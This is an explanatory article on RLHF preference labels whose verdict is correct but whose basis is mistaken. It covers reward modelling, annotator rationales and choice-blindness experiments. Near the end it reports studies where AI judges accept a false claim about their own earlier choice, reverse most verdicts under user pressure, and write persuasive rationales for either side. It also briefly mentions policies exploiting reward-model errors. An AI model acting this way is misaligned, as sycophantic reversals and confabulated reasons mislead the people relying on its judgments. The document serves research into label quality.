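# Human feedback labels that are correct for the wrong reasons, and what reward models learn from them

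## What a preference label records and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of the models' output. Usually, a person called a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which scores or compares responses the way the raters did. They then train a chatbot or other AI system to produce responses that score well. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is still one stage in training leading language models.

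Raters sometimes pick the better response for a bad reason. A rater may choose the accurate answer because it is longer or sounds more confident, without checking its accuracy. This produces a right-for-the-wrong-reason label, whose verdict is correct but whose basis (whatever actually led to the verdict) is mistaken. The label does not show its basis. How much this matters depends on what a reward model learns from such labels, and on what other models then learn from the reward model.

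### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. Finally, they train the language model further by reinforcement learning. The language model, called the policy in this step, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams in production usually keep updating the labels and the reward model instead of going through the steps only once.

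OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked outputs from the company's models. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts and had a large effect. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. At that stage the rankings affected the policy only through the reward model's scores, so the policy could not learn anything from them that the reward model had missed.

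A reward model approximates raters' judgments imperfectly, and a policy optimised too hard against it can end up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore train the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that starting model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels, most often with Direct Preference Optimization. These labels are of the same kind, so they also leave out the rater's basis for each preference.

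Many collection schemes ask raters for more than a choice between two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) presents a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people independently scored each pair from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Each also wrote a rationale of 10 to 50 words explaining their score. For each pair, the team kept the three scores that agreed best. They discarded the pair if those scores were more than two points apart, and otherwise averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They did not train reward models on pairs whose rounded average was zero.

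Much of this detail usually disappears before training. Lambert writes that graded scores are commonly reduced to a binary record of which response was preferred. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. The standard procedure does not use the rationales, because its loss function takes only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

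The rater can also be a language model. In academic work, labels from language models perform about as well as human ones, though Lambert reports that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and model labels used to train current models is not public.

### What the Bradley-Terry formula assumes

Standard reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

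P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, each a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each response a probability of one half of being preferred. If one response's reward is 2 points higher, its probability is about 88%, and if it is 4 points higher, about 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which is the same as maximising the likelihood of the raters' recorded choices.

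The formula assumes that every response has some underlying strength and that a rater's choice is a noisy indication of which response is stronger. It cannot represent ties, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, or circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). It also gives each response a reward that does not depend on the response it is compared with, and it combines all of a response's qualities, including accuracy and safety, into that one number.

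Real raters do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the choices were partly a matter of taste, so raters may well be more consistent on factual questions. The formula can account for some of this inconsistency, since it predicts that raters will sometimes switch when two responses have similar rewards. Developers who use the formula also make a stronger assumption, which Wu (2026) describes in *Aligning to Illusions* as the belief that different raters, wordings and contexts would all yield the same underlying values, so that one label per pair is enough.

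Nothing in a preference label ties the reward to accuracy. The reward represents whatever aspects of the response the rater was using, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning. Oprea and Bâra (2026) similarly note in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that people weigh correctness, clarity, politeness and more, but the reward model receives one signal with no breakdown. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which doesn't require a breakdown.

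### Two raters and one label

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. Response A reads, "About 70 °C. Air pressure there is roughly a third of its value at sea level, and water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower." Response B reads, "100 °C." Response A is correct, and it is also longer.

Two raters, Ana and Ben, judge the pair. Ana looks up the boiling point, finds that it is close to 70 °C and picks A. Ben does not know the answer and does not look it up. He picks A because it is longer and seems to have taken more work. Both raters add the same entry to the dataset, with A chosen and B rejected, and the two entries have the same effect on the loss.

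Ordinary quality control will not flag Ben's label. The filter in *HelpSteer3-Preference* removes scores that are out of line with the others, so it would keep his. The dataset's weighted Cohen's kappa is high (0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it measures agreement on verdicts, and Ana and Ben gave the same verdict. A written rationale might show that Ben's reasons differed from Ana's, but only if he knew what had influenced him and wrote it down.

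Length is a shortcut feature in this example, meaning a property that accompanies better responses in the training data without making them better. A shortcut feature that enters a dataset through the way people wrote or labelled it is called an annotation artifact. RewardBench, a test set for reward models, had one in its mathematics section, where the preferred solutions put the final answer in a box and the rejected ones put it under a heading. A reward model could have picked the preferred solutions by formatting alone. Similarly, a reward model can fit labels like Ana's and Ben's by tracking either accuracy or length.

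Verdict and basis can each be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. Two more raters, Carla and Dev, fill in the rest:

| | Sound basis | Mistaken basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict (label: A)** | Ana checks the boiling point and picks A. | Ben picks A because it is longer. |
| **Wrong verdict (label: B)** | Carla checks a good reference work, which happens to have a misprint, and picks B. | Dev remembers from school that water boils at 100 °C and picks B. |

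A preference label records only which response won. If someone who knows the answer has established that A is the right verdict, the label shows whether the annotator chose correctly, but it never shows whether the annotator's reason was sound. As Lambert notes, the winner can be merely the less incorrect of two incorrect responses.

Carla is the odd case. One could say that the misprint makes her basis mistaken too, which would leave hardly anyone with a wrong label and a sound basis. That combination does seem to be very rare among AI judges. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that when a model picked the wrong response, its critique was almost always flawed too. A wrong verdict is therefore a fairly good sign of bad reasons, but a right verdict is a much weaker sign of good ones. Anyone who audits a dataset for wrong labels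 will find Dev's but miss Ben's, which is right for bad reasons.

### Rater, judge and solver

A human rater can be right for the wrong reasons, and so can a reward model that judges responses or a model that reaches the correct answer to a problem through invalid steps. The evidence for each case is different in kind, and a rate measured in one does not apply to the others, though writers on the subject often treat them as one.

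A human rater's choice does not reveal the reason behind it, so researchers have to run experiments. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses. On some trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and some defended the rejected response in detail. This is good evidence that people can give a rationale that does not explain their actual choice. The experiment did not measure what share of ordinary labels rests on mistaken reasons.

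Reward models come in two main types. A scalar reward model outputs a single number without an explanation. Developers usually make one by adding a small layer that turns a language model's final internal state into a score. A generative reward model writes a rationale before giving its verdict. *HelpSteer3-Preference* estimates that this takes more than 100 times as much computation per judgment. In that project, writing rationales raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.2% on one test set and from 73.7% to 75.1% on another, although Lambert says generative models tend to do worse on such tests.

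A written rationale at least gives researchers something to inspect. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares rationales from two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. A user had asked for short advertisements for a product named Tips, with a limit of 100. Both models preferred the same response as a human expert. In its rationale, o3 pointed out that the losing response broke the limit and never mentioned the product's name. o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and its heading, which said the ads were under 100 characters, but didn't check whether they were. The expert had listed four points, of which o3 made three and o3-mini none. In this case o3-mini resembles Ben, though a model's rationale, like a person's, may not be the real basis for its choice. To make such comparisons in bulk, researchers use a meta-judge, a model that grades another model's rationale rather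 than its verdict.

The evidence is more direct for solvers, because each step in a mathematical argument is either valid or invalid. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that models solving a set of 500 mathematics problems very rarely reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. When models compared pairs of responses, they often reached the right verdict with a flawed critique. The paper attributes this difference to the number of possible answers. Bad reasoning seldom produces the correct solution to a mathematics problem, whereas a judge with two options is right half the time by guessing. A language model did the grading in both cases, but by different methods, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact rates. The same explanation should apply to human raters choosing between two responses, though the experiment covered only models.

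Developers can train solvers and judges in two ways. Outcome supervision rewards only the final answer or verdict. Process supervision also grades the judge's rationale or each line of the solver's working. A preference label contains only a verdict, so by itself it supports only outcome supervision of a judge. A developer who wants human guidance on the judge's reasons has to ask raters for their own reasons.

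## What raters' collected explanations show about correct labels

Several research teams have asked people to explain each label they gave, both for preference data and for older labelling tasks. Few of these teams tried to count correct labels given for the wrong reasons, but their results help show how such labels arise and how common they might be.

### Four mistaken routes to the right verdict

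In the earlier example about boiling water on Everest, Response A gives about 70 °C with an explanation, and Response B gives only "100 °C". A rater can correctly pick A on at least four kinds of mistaken basis:

- A guess. The rater has no idea which response is better and picks one at random.
- A surface cue that happens to agree with the right answer. Ben picks A because it is longer.
- A real but minor flaw. The rater marks B down for giving no explanation and never notices that its figure is wrong. The complaint is fair, but it would apply equally to a bare "70 °C".
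- A misread fact. The rater looks at the wrong row in a table of boiling points, finds 60 °C and picks A because it is closer.

These raters would mislabel different pairs. If the short response gave the right figure and the long one explained why the answer was 100 °C, Ben would pick the wrong response, and so would the rater who dislikes unexplained answers. The guesser would still be right half the time. The rater who misread the table would be right again, and would be wrong only if the other response gave a figure closer to 60 °C.

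### How many correct labels could have a mistaken basis

Suppose a rater finds the decisive flaw in 40% of pairs and always judges those pairs correctly. In the other 60%, the rater follows a cue, such as length, that points to the better response 65% of the time. The share of correct labels is then:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.40 + 0.39 = 0.79

The rater gets 79% of the labels right, but 49% of those (39% of all labels) are right for the wrong reasons.

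Other raters could reach the same accuracy in very different ways:

| Pairs where the rater finds the flaw | Accuracy on the other pairs | Correct labels | Share of correct labels with a mistaken basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 50% (guessing) | 79% | 27% |
| 40% | 65% | 79% | 49% |
| 16% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| 0% | 79% | 79% | 100% |

The first row is the best case if raters who miss the flaw do no worse than chance. Guessing between two options produces as many right labels as wrong ones, so if 21% of labels are wrong, at least 21% are right by luck. This minimum would be lower if some of the wrong labels came from raters like Carla, who checked properly but was misled by a misprint.

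Adding more raters helps with guesses, because independent guesses tend to conflict. It helps much less when raters rely on the same cue, since three raters who all miss the flaw and prefer longer responses will agree.

### Same label, different reasons

Much of the research on annotators' reasons for labels they agree on concerns natural language inference, in which an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). This task differs from comparing two AI responses, but each annotator gave the label and the reason at the same time.

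Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, recruited 48 native English speakers to label 122 pairs of sentences and explain their choices. Their dataset, LiveNLI, has 1,415 explanations, at least ten for each pair. For 16 pairs (about 13%), annotators chose the same label for very different reasons: they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. The rate could well differ for ordinary sentences, since the team mostly picked pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on.

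In one case, the first speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators labeled the pair a contradiction for different reasons, and neither misread the text. One pointed out that the speaker was sick of winter, not summer. The other inferred that someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the LiveNLI rationales and those from a second dataset, VariErr, into eight categories, such as drawing on background knowledge or noting that the text does not mention something. When four annotators all chose the same label for an item, any two of them gave the same type of reason 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% of the time in LiveNLI. Annotators who gave the same type of reason usually agreed on the label, but agreement on the label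 was a weaker sign of a shared type of reason.

Some of this variety is personal habit. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of VariErr's four annotators had written a given label and rationale. It was right 57% of the time from a single example and 96% from the average of 50 examples, compared with 25% for guessing. They treat one annotator's reason as a valid alternative to another's, even when they train a model to imitate only one annotator.

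Annotators also give different reasons when they highlight words instead of writing explanations. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) analysed responses from 744 people in six groups defined by age and ethnicity. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and highlighted the words that supported their choice. The researchers compared highlights only on the 522 of 1,243 items where all six groups had given the same label. White annotators' highlights overlapped more with other people's on average, and young Black annotators' overlapped less, especially on reviews. One question asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, and the agreed answer was a bus depot. There seems to be more than one reasonable basis for that answer. As Jakobsen and colleagues point out, one person might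 rely on "people standing" and another on "a line outside".

A different reason is mistaken if it is false, irrelevant to what the rater was supposed to judge, or too weak to support the verdict. The rater who misread the table gave a false reason, and Ben gave an irrelevant one. The rater who objected only to the missing explanation gave a true and relevant reason, but it was too weak to settle which answer was correct.

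None of these four studies checked every rationale in this way, and some of the differences they found may be mistakes. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the first sentence describes an author's hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the second says the hunches were unrealistic. Three of the four LiveNLI annotators chose contradiction. One of them argued that someone writing about a topic probably knows enough to have fairly realistic hunches. Another wrote only that the text did not state that the hunches were unrealistic, which under the task's rules is a reason to choose neutral. Hong and colleagues record these as two types of reasoning, but the second looks more like an error.

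### Reasons that annotators later rejected

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring mistaken reasons, because its annotators later judged the reasons they had collected. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labeled 500 items and wrote one sentence in support of each label they chose, producing 1,933 pairs of label and rationale. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each rationale made sense for its label. They saw all the pairs, including their own, with no names attached. They upheld 88.6% of their own pairs, and 82.8% of pairs were upheld by at least two of the three other annotators.

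When annotators reject a label and its rationale as a pair, the label may be wrong, or it may be correct and only the rationale bad. The published totals roughly separate the two cases. Annotators did not uphold 221 of their own rationales. Of the 878 distinct labels across the 500 items, 129 lost every supporting rationale, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues count these as errors. Each of the 129 accounts for at least one of the 221 rationales, so at most 92 belonged to surviving labels, which is at most 5.1% of the rationales behind those labels (92 of 1,804). The same calculation with the other annotators' judgments gives at most 5.7% (96 of 1,697).

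Even some of those 92 were probably not wrong reasons for a correct label. In one published example, the statement was that Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert people or expand their territory, and the claim was that the Jesuit presence had helped with both. All four annotators correctly labeled this a contradiction. One annotator's rationale mentioned only the territory, which made it incomplete but not wrong, and that annotator later answered "I don't know" when asked whether it made sense. In another example, an annotator rejected their own rationale for the label "neutral" and accepted a colleague's for "entailment", so they had apparently changed their mind about the label.

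However, an annotator may repeat a mistake a month later and uphold a bad reason. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the data and found that whether annotators rejected their own rationales depended far more on the annotator than on the item. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 1.19 between annotators and 0.05 between items. There were only four annotators, so a more self-critical group could have produced a quite different figure.

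The odds of a label differing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. This result is somewhat circular, because Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous items partly from the annotations themselves.

In LiveNLI, Jiang and colleagues found six responses, on three items, whose rationales showed that the annotator had misread a sentence. All six labels differed from the other annotators' labels, so none was an obvious case of being right by mistake. Six responses are too few to support a general rule, and a misreading should be more likely to produce the right label in a preference comparison, which has two options instead of three.

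### Whether asking for a reason improves the label

Asking raters for reasons might make them more careful, even if nobody reads the reasons. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, tested this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers rated how relevant web pages were to search queries on a four-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings with existing expert judgments. In one version of the task, workers gave only a rating, while in another they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it.

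The second version produced more accurate ratings, even though the researchers ignored the pasted sentences when calculating accuracy. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took only slightly longer with this version, averaging 29 seconds compared with 27 seconds without the excerpt.

In a third version, a second worker saw the first worker's rating and excerpt and could confirm or correct the rating. This improved accuracy again with the same number of workers and at the same cost. Dropping ratings whose excerpts overlapped little with other workers' excerpts also helped.

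*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer account of the same experiment, so it does not count as a second confirmation. It also mentions an earlier project in which three trusted annotators took twice as long when they had to highlight their reasons, so other tasks may not share the small increase in time seen on Mechanical Turk. After the experiment, the group used the design on a larger scale to collect about 25,000 judgments for *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018).

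McDonnell and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the task properly, and that workers expect someone might check. If so, asking for reasons should mainly reduce guessing. What raters do instead of guessing then matters a great deal, and accuracy alone does not show it. Take a rater who finds the decisive flaw in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest. This rater gets 70% of labels right, and 43% of the correct ones have a mistaken basis. There are at least two ways to improve:

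- The rater stops guessing and follows a cue that is right 65% of the time. Accuracy rises to 79%, and the share of correct labels with a mistaken basis rises to 49%.
- The rater reads more carefully, finds the flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. Accuracy rises to 80%, and the share with a mistaken basis falls to 25%.

The gain in accuracy is almost the same, so the Mechanical Turk result is good evidence that the labels improved but weaker evidence that the reasons did. Some improvement in the reasons is still likely, because a worker who has to quote the page has to at least look at it.

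Clearer instructions can also change what raters pay attention to. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test set for reward models that judge responses about images. In pilot rounds, some annotators marked responses down over details that the image left unclear, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and omissions. The rate at which all three annotators agreed on whether a response was correct then rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and the rate of non-disagreement in comparisons between two responses rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

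The team did not ask annotators for reasons. The new instructions were meant to reduce verdicts based on minor or doubtful flaws, and the higher agreement suggests they worked. It doesn't prove that the verdicts became more accurate, since annotators can also agree because they rely on the same cue.

### Free text, highlights and lists

The form of a rationale affects what we can learn from it. In the dataset described in *HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion to HelpSteer3-Preference, rationales are written as free text. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions worked on general, scientific and technical, coding and multilingual prompts, some from longer conversations. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the annotators for all but the multilingual tasks.

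Annotators wrote feedback on how helpful each response was. The team combined the feedback for each task and gave it to separate groups of annotators, who edited the responses accordingly. The team wanted to train one model to write feedback and another to act on it. The editing step could also expose some mistaken reasons, because an editor who has to fix a supposed error may notice that it isn't one. By contrast, nobody had to act on the rationales that Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer3-Preference.

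Free-text explanations can cover anything, including facts that a response left out, but they are hard to check automatically. McDonnell and colleagues cite earlier crowdsourcing work in which many workers submitted unhelpful text when they had to give open-ended feedback. The team asked its own workers for excerpts instead, because a program can confirm that an excerpt comes from the page and measure how much two workers' excerpts overlap.

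People still disagree about which passages matter. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) describe a set of news articles in which two annotators looked for signs of forced labour. Their agreement was 0.81 on labels and 0.73 on highlighted passages, though the two scores use different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable. Brandl and Eberle also had three people highlight evidence for or against claims about climate change. Their word-by-word agreement was only 0.36 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Some claims were vague, such as one that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or place given.

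Highlights have other limits for preference data. A rater can't highlight something that is missing, and two raters can highlight the same words for different reasons. Ana and Ben could both highlight all of Response A, Ana because she had checked it and Ben because it was long.

An itemised list is easier to grade, because someone can check each point separately. In the earlier example, the human expert who judged the advertisements for Tips listed four points, which made it possible to count how many each model had found. But a list does not show which point decided the verdict. A rater could note both that "100 °C" is wrong and that it comes with no explanation, but have decided because of the missing explanation and added the error afterwards. Asking raters to name the most important flaw would help, and would also make it easier to spot verdicts that rest on a minor one.

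### What is known about preference raters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, analyzes the reasons raters gave for their preferences. The team used a language model to check each written justification for 24 factors, such as politeness, empathy and persuasiveness. About 90.1% of justifications mentioned factors close to the qualities that HelpSteer rates, like helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Only 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, meaning how closely a response matched the user's views or wording.

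The team takes this as a sign that its guidance to focus on substance worked. That may be right, but the analysis records only which topics raters mentioned. A rater who misread a fact, or who focused on a trivial error and missed a serious one, would still count as discussing correctness. Raters who know they are supposed to judge substance also have a reason not to mention length or tone, even if they know it influenced them.

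None of these studies directly estimates how often human preference raters are right for the wrong reason. The figure of 49% comes from invented inputs. VariErr's ceiling of about 5% comes from four trained people who spent roughly three minutes on each pair of short sentences and had no facts to look up. Preference raters often compare long responses with many claims they would need to check, so their rate could easily be higher.

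Directly estimating how often correct labels are given for the wrong reasons would require pairs of responses with a known decisive flaw, explanations raters wrote as they chose, and a reviewer to judge whether each explanation identified that flaw. Such a study would still count mistaken explanations, which may differ from the raters' actual reasons.

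## Whether a written reason is the reason the rater acted on

Suppose Ben, who picked the longer answer about Everest, has to explain his choice in a sentence. He might write "A is longer", but he might just as easily write "A is more accurate". A is more accurate, so a reviewer would probably accept that reason, but Ben never checked whether it was true. He may have given it sincerely, if he looked back at A, thought it sounded right and assumed that this was why he had picked it.

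A rationale is therefore evidence, rather than a record, of why the rater reached a verdict. The strength of that evidence depends on how well people know what led to their own judgments, which psychologists have studied for decades.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier experiments and added several of their own. In the best known of these, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly everyone denied it had mattered.

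In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such cues doubled the share of expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

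Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the process behind it. In several experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation made predictions very similar to the participants' reports. On this account, people report the real cause correctly only when it is noticeable and plausible.

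If this holds for preference raters, some rationales will be more reliable than others. Ana looked up the boiling point, which is a noticeable and plausible reason to prefer Response A, so she would probably report it correctly. Length is a less respectable reason, so Ben would probably cite accuracy too, and anyone using the rationales to count labels given for the wrong reasons would count too few. This is an inference from Nisbett and Wilson's theory, which they did not test on people labelling data.

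They acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that position may have been only one of several causes. The experiments also left open whether people could report accurately under other conditions, such as when researchers coached them or interrupted them mid-judgment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, argues that people who cite the stockings as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. Even if that is right, the shoppers' explanations left out something that had affected their choices, which is the problem for anyone who relies on written reasons.

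### Choices that experimenters swapped

The stockings experiment showed a pattern across a group, but it could not show that any particular shopper's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

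Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when swaps they reported later are included. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had. Others were clearly still describing their original choice, such as one who praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

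Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Hall (2010) also found it with the taste of jam and the smell of tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even for flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

However, people may notice more swaps than they mention. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer-based experiments with 64 people and swapped eight of each person's choices. When asked afterwards to pick out the swapped pairs, participants identified about 65% of the swaps they had not reported at the time. The figure was 83% for colour photographs of varied scenes but only 29% for black-and-white faces. Participants' pupils also widened during unreported swaps, which suggests surprise. Many said they had assumed they had pressed the wrong key or that the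 swaps were part of the experiment.

Some of those later identifications may have been guesses, but an earlier computer-based experiment in Singapore supports the same conclusion. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that the 32 participants noted only 16.9% of swaps at the time, though 75% of the participants reported a swap either then or when the researchers later asked about problems.

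Grassi and colleagues make a good case that people know more about their choices than the 13% figure suggests, but this doesn't make people's written reasons more trustworthy. Ten participants in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap at the time, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Those eight knowingly explained a choice they had not made, apparently because the task called for an explanation. A rater who has to fill in a text box before moving on to the next pair is in a similar position.

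### Swapped choices between AI responses

Wu applied the same method to preference labels in the experiment where 50 people missed 91% of 200 swaps. Each participant compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. Four of the pairs involved a swap, and the page asking for an explanation did not show the response the participant had actually chosen. Of the 50 participants, 39 did not comment on any of their four swaps.

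Wu then sorted the 200 explanations by which response they described. Apart from the few that objected to the swap, there were three kinds:

| Kind of explanation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detected: objects to the swap | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Recall: describes the response the rater had really chosen | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus's aims that match the chosen response |
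| Accepted: describes the response on the page | 21% | Praises a list of steps that the chosen response lacked |
| Generic: could describe either response | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

In one of the accepted cases, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The participant praised this information as specific and accurate.

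Only the accepted explanations, about a fifth of the total, clearly gave a reason that could not have produced the choice. In the recall explanations, participants described the response they had originally chosen even though they were looking at a different one, so what they wrote had some connection to their original judgment. Similarly, *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that when participants did not detect a swap, 62% of their responses still followed their original preference. We can learn almost nothing from the generic explanations about why participants chose as they did. So although participants did not mention 91% of the swaps, the share of invented reasons could be much lower.

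The objection from Grassi and colleagues also applies here. Wu found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described the manipulation afterwards even though they hadn't objected to any swap at the time. Language models sorted most of the explanations, with manual checks, and a second round of review changed the category of 13 explanations. Professional labelling platforms also often keep both responses on the screen, which should make a swap easier to notice.

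### AI judges told that they had chosen the other response

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses, picking one from each pair and explaining why. Wu then replied as if the model had picked the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

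Each model could reread its first answer, which was still in the conversation, so the low rates do not show that the models knew why they had chosen as they did. In another version, the models first gave their choice without an explanation. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still corrected the mistake almost every time.

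Most models reversed their choices far more often under pressure. In this version, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median reversal rate was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable data.

Models can also write a convincing explanation for either verdict. DeepSeek-V3 rejected a response as vague and unhelpful, but after Wu told the model it had preferred that response, it praised the response for giving specific information. The second rationale cannot explain the original choice, but this does not prove that the first one did. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to sway.

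### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Wu sees choice blindness as a sign that many recorded preferences are unstable. To test how much wrong labels harm reward models, Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the HH-RLHF pairs, then trained two reward models on the data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell only slightly at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. The reward margin, the average difference in reward between the chosen and rejected responses, shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

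The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why. Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time. The matching difference in reward is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If someone flips a random 20% of the labels, A now wins this often:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The difference in reward falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. That is less than half the earlier difference, but A still has the higher reward, and accuracy depends only on which reward is higher.

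A smaller margin is therefore not necessarily harmful if the responses stay in the same order. To test for practical harm, Wu used the reward models with smaller margins to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, as expected, because labels flipped half the time contain no information about which response raters preferred. Wu also notes that every reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, but this would happen with any scorer, since adding candidates can raise the highest score but never lower it. The test did not include reinforcement learning.

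Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly eliminated the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Flipping 30% of labels at random also raised the correlation between the smaller model's rewards and length from 0.16 to 0.29.

However, Wu varied only the number of flipped labels, which are wrong. Labels like Ben's are right but were chosen for a mistaken reason, so the thresholds of 16% and 33% don't show how many of them a reward model can tolerate.

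### Whether explaining changes the verdict

Asking for a reason can also change the judgment. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither.

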